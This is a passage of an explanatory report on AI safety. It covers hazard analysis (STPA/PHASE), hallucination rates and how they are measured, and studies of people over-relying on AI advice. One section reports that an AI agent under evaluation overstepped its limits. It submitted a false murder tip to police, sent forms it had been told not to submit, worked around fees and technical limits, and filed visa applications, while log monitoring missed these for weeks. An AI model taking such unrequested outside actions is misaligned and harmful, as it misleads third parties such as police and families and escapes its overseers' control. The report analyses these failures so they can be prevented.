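Rismani later carried out STPA on three real systems with Dobbe and Moon. The first was a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The second was a Canadian project to adjust insulin doses automatically for people with diabetes, using software that learns by trial and error. The third was image generators used by artists who sketch out scenes for videos. The researchers turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for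 AI Systems).

They found that STPA's main concepts and steps worked for AI but needed adapting in ways that depended on the system. A doctor decides what to do about a sepsis warning, whereas the insulin software acts without anyone approving the dose. Engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what counts as unsafe, such as a plane crash, but people disagree about the harms of AI. A team working on an image generator may have to decide whose objections to a picture count before it can list its losses.

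According to Rismani and colleagues, PHASE helps analysts find hazards that build up from several separate problems, consider social causes, trace a harm to someone who can prevent it, and keep watching for new hazards. Tracing would be especially useful to the pharmacy, because the woman's fall leads back to whoever decided that one copy a night was enough, and that person may never have seen it as a safety decision. But the researchers drew these conclusions from reflecting on their own analyses, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with teams using another method.

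In 2025 Mylius applied STPA to a company's internal use of an advanced AI agent and found that it could identify causes that less structured methods may miss. Leading AI companies had already published safety frameworks, but according to Mylius these mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts rather than any systematic way of looking for hazards.

The work can take a long time, though the PHASE researchers needed only one preliminary meeting and a published paper for the sepsis system. The insulin project took monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months, and the image generators took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Mylius also describes a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to a service's reliability. They found defects, and doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4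 major incidents". That would make the effort worthwhile for Google. A pharmacy chain might reasonably do the same work for repeat prescriptions but not for opening hours.

Analysts also need access to the people who build the system. The PHASE researchers chose their cases partly because they could work closely with the development teams. A pharmacy that rents its model from an AI company will probably never get that access. It can still draw the model as a single box and study its inputs and outputs. The pharmacy could have found the problem with the nightly copy this way, but it could not predict how the model's answers might change after the supplier updates it.

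STPA also gives no estimate of likelihood, so the pharmacy has to make its own. Suppose repeats fall due every 30 days, and the next copy happens 12 hours after a dose change on average. Then about one dose change in 60 would coincide with an order at the old dose. If the chain's customers have 6,000 dose changes a year, that makes about 100 wrong orders. Most would do little damage, but the team would need to estimate separately how many patients would notice the mistake and how many would be harmed.

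### An agent's false tip to the police

An AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or filling in forms, is called an *agent*. An agent can hurt people who never read its output, including through actions nobody requested. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form as though it were a possible witness and submitted it.

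The people at risk were all third parties, including the victim's family, the detectives, and anyone who might have come under suspicion because of an invented sighting. The actual damage seems to have been small, because the site marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the Philadelphia case along with others and says that they had minimal real-world impact. That describes the outcome fairly, but Anthropic can't take much credit for it because, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out, nothing on the company's side stopped the tip.

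In STPA terms, Anthropic's testers controlled the model through their instructions, and the model acted on the website through its form. The testers had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". "Destructive" is a poor test for a form, because a false tip destroys nothing on the website. The harm depends on who reads the form and what they do about it. A usable rule would have to cover that, for example by banning submissions to any real organisation that hadn't agreed to take part.

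In a related test, Claude had instructions to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Novaknown quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude submitted several of them by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. Claude misunderstood the website, much as the assistant in the blood pressure tablets case misunderstood the prescription.

Feedback was missing in Philadelphia too. The model left the name and contact fields blank, so the police had nobody to reply to. The spam filter limited the harm by keeping the tip from detectives, but it also meant that no officer would contact Anthropic to ask about it. Anthropic's logs recorded the submission, but nobody at the company noticed it for ten weeks.

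According to Novaknown's timeline, nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. The company began going through old test logs in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving the tests it considered lower-risk until last. It found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The nine days between finding the tip and reporting it are harder to excuse. Anthropic says that it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete, but the police say that Anthropic had already shut down the test on 28 September.

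Reading the logs of the most dangerous tests first is sensible, but when people misjudge which tests are dangerous, they also take longer to see the evidence that would correct them. In FMEA terms, a low severity score had made the failure harder to detect. The delay may have had other consequences. Novaknown, citing press reports, says that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, 19 of them in August, while the tip was still undiscovered. The department processed none of them. An automatic alert whenever an agent submitted a form to an outside website might have exposed the problem in July.

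Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. This explanation fits the cases where Claude got past a fee or a technical limit better than it fits the Philadelphia case. No instruction there prohibited submitting the form, so a model that respected every restriction might still have sent the tip.

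Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That deals with the Philadelphia problem more directly, because a model without internet access can't submit a form to anyone outside the company. STPA makes the weak points easy to see, but this analysis starts from a known accident, so it doesn't prove that a team would have found them beforehand. The pharmacy can't copy Anthropic's remedy, because an assistant cut off from the ordering system can't order prescriptions. Instead, the pharmacy could have a pharmacist compare each day's orders with the next morning's copy of the surgery's list, and phone any patient whose dose had changed.

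## Who is hurt when a feature states something false?

In the fever syrup case, the pharmacy assistant passed on a wrong record. A language model can also state something false when every record is right, often as confidently as it states the truth. The damage depends largely on who receives the false statement and whether they can check it.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the text mentions someone's birthday only once or not at all, the model can produce a plausible date that is probably wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different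 wrong dates.

They also prove that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random falsehoods, then sorts them into true and false by how likely the model would be to write each one. The model's rate of false statements will be at least roughly twice the share sorted wrongly, so if 5% are sorted wrongly, at least about 10% of what the model states will be false. There is a simpler estimate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

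In the second stage, developers refine the model and judge it by its test results. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the score only when the model was more likely right than wrong. People who rate answers during training also encourage guessing, because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

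*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. A feature can still avoid some false statements by declining to answer. The same paper cites evidence that larger models carry signals of their own uncertainty, which developers could use when they train a model to decline.

### How often current models are wrong

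Published rates for recent models differ widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as health, law and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model answers wrongly, partly or not at all. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third lowest, at 8%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model knows a lot.

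Claude Fable 5.2 has the most correct answers, 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is more than half of the questions it failed to get right. A pharmacy would want to know the share of all questions answered wrongly, which can't be worked out from the hallucination rate alone.

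These results are improving fast. In April 2026, the best net score on the previous version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test was 33. The best score has since doubled, even though the company removed questions that had become too easy.

Models do much worse on obscure material. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and a second model asked follow-up questions. Outside programming, the model under test had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looked up the source. A claim failed if the source did not exist or did not support the claim. Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer at the time, failed on about 30% of claims with web search and 60% without. Search does not prevent every failure because a model can cite a real medical guideline and still invent the guideline's recommendations.

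Those figures are probably too high for everyday questions. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a rate of around 1% on an older test of well-documented topics, even without search. The automated judge also disagreed with human checkers roughly one time in eight on whether a source supported a claim.

For the pharmacy, the definition of hallucination matters more than the exact rate. Fan and colleagues count claims that lack support and treat errors from stale data as a separate problem. Even an excellent hallucination test based on that definition would miss the double dose in the fever syrup answer, because the product record exists and does give ten millilitres.

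Refusals also make error rates harder to interpret. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models recommend nonexistent software packages (bundles of ready-made code). Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate per answer, 2.15%, but the highest per package named, 5.02%. It had refused nearly a third of the requests, and refusals lower the per-answer rate because they contain no invented packages.

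| Measurement | What counts as an error | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, hallucination rate | Wrong answer | Questions not answered correctly | 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Artificial Analysis, calculated from the net score | Wrong answer | All questions | About 12% for Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Fan and colleagues | Claim whose source is missing or doesn't support it | Checkable claims | About 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
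| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Package that doesn't exist | Packages named | 3.6% to 5.0% across five models |

### Voters who act on the answer

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from popular Google searches. Gardner, the nonprofit's founder, reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each product supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%.

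Many of the errors would have done a voter no harm. The researchers judged that 5.9% of the answers could lead someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. That figure is much closer to a measure of harm, although nobody checked whether any real voters lost a vote.

Other election tests found much higher failure rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in May, Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots. The failure rate was 90% when the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources. The tests covered different products and questions, but much of the gap between 5.9% and 90% comes from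 differences in what the researchers counted as a failure.

### People whom the answer describes

A voter can at least check an answer against the election office's website, but someone a chatbot falsely describes as a criminal may not know the answer exists.

James Keene, an author and television producer who says he once worked undercover for the FBI, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence, and later said it was for murdering three women. Google allegedly cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, but Keene says the article didn't mention one. If he is right, Google attributed invented content to a real source, a failure that Fan and colleagues found to be common. Readers who trust Wikipedia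 would have had little reason to look further.

Keene also alleges that false statements kept appearing until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them. In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Google had not responded to it by 15 October, and Keene has not yet proved his claims.

Google is fighting similar claims elsewhere. In July 2026 it failed to get a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A Munich court has ruled against Google, finding that AI Overviews had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content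 rather than as search results, which would make the company directly liable for their contents. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

Whatever the courts decide, Keene's complaint shows that people need a way to report false statements about themselves, and that corrections have to last. Accuracy tests don't check for either. Removing one bad answer may not be enough, because the model can repeat the claim in new words when someone phrases the question differently.

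### Patients with invented words in their records

Some false statements enter a file without anyone asking a question. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text software, and found that about 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these invented passages, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence or a false claim about a person. One speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

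The speech-to-text model Whisper invented more text when recordings contained long stretches without speech. Long pauses are common in people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. A hospital that measured only the average error rate would miss that the software was least reliable for these patients, who may also find it hardest to correct its mistakes.

The recordings came from research interviews, and the tests date from 2023, so the 1% may not hold for today's medical software. But Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one ever said*, that more than 30,000 clinicians used a Whisper-based product from the company Nabla. Nabla said it knew about the problem and was addressing it. Its product deleted the original audio, for what the company called data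 safety reasons. If the software invents an allergy and the doctor doesn't notice, the next doctor has no recording to check, and the patient may never read the file.

### Courts with invented citations

Courts are in a better position, since anyone can look up a legal citation. The lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of cases in which someone relied on material that an AI system had made up, typically citations of judgments that don't exist. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. It had listed 149 in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The database therefore grew by about 90 cases a month in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about 150 a month since.

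Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material; an opponent's allegation isn't enough. It makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The count leaves out inventions that lawyers caught before filing and those that courts missed. It also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Some of the growth in the count may come from wider use of AI or closer checking, even if the models are getting better.

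When an AI system invents a legal citation, it can hurt the lawyer who files it and others who may never have used the system. The other side may have to pay its own lawyers to search for a judgment that doesn't exist, and the judge spends time on it that other cases needed. The client may lose an argument that real cases would have supported. Checking citations limits the damage, but the company that supplied the model doesn't pay for the checking.

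### Why an average error rate is a poor guide

Models make more errors on some kinds of question than on others. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), they failed on 31.7% of questions with numerical or statistical answers, but on fewer than 9% of those about years and historical periods. Some of the models are old, so the gap is more useful to a team than the rates themselves. The higher failure rate on numerical questions is a concern for a pharmacy, where doses, strengths and the hours between tablets are all numbers.

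A user's language can affect whether they get an answer at all, as well as whether the answer is correct. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, against 14% for the same questions in English. A voter who can't find out the deadline may miss it, just like one who gets the wrong date. A team that counted only false statements would overlook this harm and might conclude that the Spanish version was safer.

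Suppose the pharmacy is choosing between two versions of its assistant. Each month customers ask 8,000 questions about opening hours and 2,000 about doses.

| | Wrong opening hours | Wrong doses | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 240 (3%) | 2 (0.1%) | 2.4% |
| Version B | 80 (1%) | 20 (1%) | 1.0% |

A manager who saw only the last column would choose Version B, which looks more than twice as good there but gives out ten times as many wrong doses.

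Even within one type of question, the same error harms some people more than others. If a chatbot gives a voter registration deadline that is a week too late, someone who is already registered is unaffected, but someone who has just moved to another state may miss the real deadline and be unable to vote. People who ask about a deadline are also more likely than average to need it. The team therefore has to consider who asks each question as well as how often the answer is wrong.

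### What a team should measure for its own feature

The pharmacy can start with real customer questions, with names removed, and sort them by subject and language. A pharmacist then grades each answer as right, wrong, incomplete or declined, and separately marks those that could injure someone who followed them. Keeping the four grades separate stops the team from making the assistant look safer by having it refuse more often. The pharmacist should grade against the current medicine label rather than the assistant's own database, because otherwise the old syrup dose would count as correct.

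ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) has a useful design for comparing groups. It put 20 questions to each of six models for each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish. Each model gave 400 answers, which was enough to compare the two languages, but only 20 for any one state in one language. The pharmacy would also have too few answers in each group if it split its sample too finely.

Finding rare errors takes large samples. If the assistant got 1% of doses wrong, a pharmacist who checked 300 dose answers would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no mistakes. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the pharmacist would have to check about 3,000 answers without finding an error. Few pharmacies would check that many answers about opening hours, but it may be worth doing for children's doses. Software could do much of the checking by comparing each dose with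 the label and sending mismatches to a person.

The team should test the assistant inside the finished app, with its real instructions and records, using both opening and follow-up questions. It should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. When the assistant states something false about a person, the team can record how long a correction takes, then ask the same question in several other ways to see whether the claim comes back.

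## Why do people act on wrong answers, and what makes them stop?

By grading answers, the pharmacy learns how often its assistant is wrong. How often customers get hurt also depends on what they do with the wrong answers. For any one answer, the chance of harm is a product of four probabilities:

P(harm) = P(wrong answer) × P(accepted, given wrong) × P(acted on, given accepted) × P(damage, given acted on)

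In the fever syrup case, the assistant stated a wrong dose, the parent believed it and poured that amount, and the amount was enough to make a small child ill. The pharmacy could have intervened at any of these steps. For example, it could have sold the new syrup with a syringe too small to hold a double dose, which would have made the wrong answer harder to act on.

People can also make mistakes when they rely on a system to warn them and it doesn't. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a review of how surgeons use decision software, distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. A customer on blood thinners who buys ibuprofen because the assistant didn't warn against it has made an error of omission.

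### Can a more accurate model leave the harm unchanged?

Suppose a pharmacy's customers ask its assistant 24,000 questions a year about doses, and it gets 1% wrong, which makes 240 wrong answers. Customers accept 40% of these (96) and act on three-quarters of the ones they accept (72). If one in eight of those actions does damage, nine people are hurt. The pharmacy then buys a model that makes half as many errors. Customers notice that it is nearly always right and stop reading the label, so they now accept 80% of its 120 wrong answers. That is 96 again, and nine people are still hurt.

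The effect is limited because people can't accept more than 100% of wrong answers. If the new model made a fifth as many errors, injuries would fall by at least half even if customers believed every answer.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, shows how better AI can lead to worse decisions even when people behave sensibly. In this mathematical model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good, and an AI gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. The number *a* describes the AI's precision. At *a* = 1 the score is pure noise, and the score becomes more reliable as *a* grows. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score *s* is good is:

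s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can also study the application, which takes effort but always gives the right answer. Suppose the effort is worthwhile only if relying on the AI carries more than a 10% chance of a mistake. At *a* = 2, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the candidate is good, so the recruiter studies the application and decides correctly. At *a* = 3, the same score means a 94% chance, so the recruiter trusts the AI and is wrong about 6% of the time. Decisions are perfect with a useless AI, because the recruiter checks everyone, and with a perfect AI, but they are worse in between. Dell'Acqua argues that they would still be worse in between if checking could fail.

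In an experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applicants' maths ability from 44 CVs, and checked their answers against the applicants' real test results. The recruiters knew how good their AI was. Those with a better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with a worse one.

Other research suggests this result is not typical. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for target letters while a mock model drew boxes around likely ones. As the model became more accurate, people did better overall, although they more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulated raising the AI's accuracy from 50% to 90%, which made clinicians about eight percentage points more likely to follow it. The error rate of beginners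 on complex tasks still fell from 41% to 9%. A simulation depends on its assumptions, but reliance would have to rise far more to cancel such a gain. A better model will therefore usually reduce harm, though by less than the drop in its error rate would suggest.

### Two measures of reliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that over-reliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling. Someone may distrust a chatbot and follow it anyway because checking takes too long, so a survey about trust can't measure over-reliance.

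Researchers can measure it by having people answer a question, showing them the AI's answer and letting them change their own. This gives two rates:

- *Adopting right advice*: when the person began with a wrong answer and the AI was right, how often did the person switch to the AI's answer?
- *Resisting wrong advice*: when the person began with the right answer and the AI was wrong, how often did the person keep it?

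Ideally, people would follow the AI's advice whenever it is right and reject it whenever it is wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on following correct advice and 0% on rejecting wrong advice, and someone who ignores it scores the reverse. An average accuracy score combines the two, so it can rise while people get worse at rejecting wrong advice.

The resistance rate covers only people who already had the right answer. The parent who asked about the syrup had no dose in mind to check the answer against. Good resistance among doctors doesn't mean the public will catch the same mistakes.

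### Doctors and an assistant with citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used both measures in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and cites the passages behind its answers. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The doctors then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and made a final choice.

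The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. They took CORA's advice in 64.3% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and rejected it in 64.6% of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right. They were clearly using some judgement, but they still gave up a right answer about a third of the time when CORA's advice was wrong.

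The citations made a large difference to both rates.

| | Doctor saw no supporting citation | Doctor thought at least one citation supported CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

In the 23 cases in the bottom right cell, a doctor began with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, which a citation seemed to support. The doctors abandoned their right answer in 15 of these cases. These 23 cases are not the same as the 23 spoiled answers.

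Trusting the citations was generally reasonable. When most of the doctors who rated a question saw at least one supporting source, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without proving the answer, and the doctors did not reliably notice when this happened.

This part of the evidence is thin. It rests on 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The doctors judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated a citation highly because the answer had already convinced them. Nobody answered twice without CORA, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from answering a second time.

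CORA also ran on an older open model, Llama-4 Scout, which the researchers chose because a clinic could run it on its own computers. In a separate test on recent case reports, CORA got 80.5% right with GPT-5 and 62.2% with Llama 4. With newer models, doctors would have fewer wrong answers to resist, but the remaining ones might be just as convincing.

Experience makes people less likely to act on wrong answers, but it doesn't protect them enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which people who read mammograms were about 80% accurate when the software's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

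Whether people catch an AI's mistakes also depends on the task. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases against a list of requirements with an AI's help and caught most of its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the researchers picked questions on which a model had low confidence, and people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more often than not. The court reviewers may have done better because they had definite requirements to check, while someone facing a hard question may have nothing to compare the answer with.

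### Advisers that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant after a few mistakes. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often it persuaded participants in that fifth conversation when the adviser was an AI model.

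| Experiment | Last question | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Mixed | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One they had right and were sure about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One they had right and were sure about | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | One they were sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

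People learned to discount a bad adviser only when they found out the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Even with feedback, the always-wrong adviser still persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their answer.

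After the second experiment, participants said the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes than the others, but noticing this hadn't changed whom they followed.

Conversation itself seems to persuade people. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message giving the supposed right answer. On the last question, 17% of them changed their minds, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who also had to argue for whichever side the researchers assigned. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the model recognised it as an AI.

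These percentages would probably be lower for an ordinary assistant. The researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and let them make things up, and the participants had little at stake. The effect of feedback is more dependable than the percentages, because the third experiment assigned feedback at random and confirmed the difference between the first two.

### The public and medical chatbots

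*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, found a different problem. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and how urgently the patient needed care. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

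When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming a condition.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, and participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models missed conditions partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Choosing among the suggestions wasn't easy, because the models made about two per conversation and only a third were right.

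The models in the trial are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. But the trial shows a weakness in the usual way of estimating the first probability in the chain, because a tester who types in complete questions will find fewer wrong answers than customers get. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, which did better than real people. The pharmacy may find problems in a session with twenty customers that thousands of automated tests miss.

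### Do warnings and sources help?

The easiest remedy is a line saying that the assistant can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested such a warning in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a trial published in *Medical Education*. They gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read an argument for the other, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a warning and 15.3% without.

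The trial doesn't fully support its title. The researchers had made the cases ambiguous, so changing a diagnosis wasn't necessarily a mistake. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice little weight even without a warning, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. The result is also imprecise, since the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. A warning might still work on people who trust a chatbot too much, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues make that doubtful. They told participants in the instructions that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, yet most participants in the first two experiments still deferred to it.

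Specific warnings look more promising than general ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people respond to false answers and finds the weakest and most mixed results for general warnings. It also describes a study of three kinds of task in which people caught more errors after learning where the AI tended to fail. So "Check that your bottle is the same strength" would probably be more useful to a parent than "AI can make mistakes".

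Blanchard and colleagues conclude that sources can reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier, while explanations can make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and correct explanations did not significantly improve them.

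Sources can help only if people look at them. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people were given six questions, a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and a button for searching the web. Participants over-relied on the chatbot. Some checked every answer and others checked none, which depended more on their existing attitudes than on the answer. The chatbot's answers contained working links, but only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants opened came from those links. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm, friendly tone, so a pharmacy could reasonably keep its assistant's tone neutral when giving doses.

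The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did read the sources, but a citation could still mislead them. In the fever syrup case, citing the out-of-date product record would only have made the wrong dose more convincing. A useful source would let the parent check the answer against something independent. Before it states a dose, the assistant could tell the parent what strength it has assumed and ask them to read the strength on the bottle.

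### Does it help to decide first?

People who commit to an answer before they see the AI's will probably have something to defend. Some earlier work supports this. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), prompts to deliberate can reduce over-reliance, although people like them less.

A recent experiment found no such benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but set its accuracy to 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and zero for the last ten. Half the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer.

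Overall accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who had decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Their unaided judgements had not become less accurate, so they were giving up right answers. They lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. Only 12.5% of all participants reported noticing that the AI was getting worse, rising to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes.

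An AI that goes from excellent to always wrong in 40 recordings is unusual, and a slower decline might have different effects. But the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study and the participants in Jones and colleagues' study also answered before seeing any advice, and both groups still gave up many right answers. Deciding first may help some people, but hospitals and pharmacies can't depend on it as a safeguard.

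Training and better displays have similar limits. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* (NEJM Clinician) describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned significantly worse when researchers had planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen people use to review an AI agent's work. Reviewers found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. A clearer screen for checking repeat orders might therefore save pharmacists time without helping them catch more errors.

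### What feedback can and can't do

Feedback had the clearest effect in these experiments, but it has a serious drawback. People learned from it to trust a good adviser, and they kept trusting that adviser when it made its first mistake. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the last piece of advice was always wrong. When the adviser had been right until then, 67% of people who had received feedback gave up a right answer, compared with only 38% of those who hadn't.

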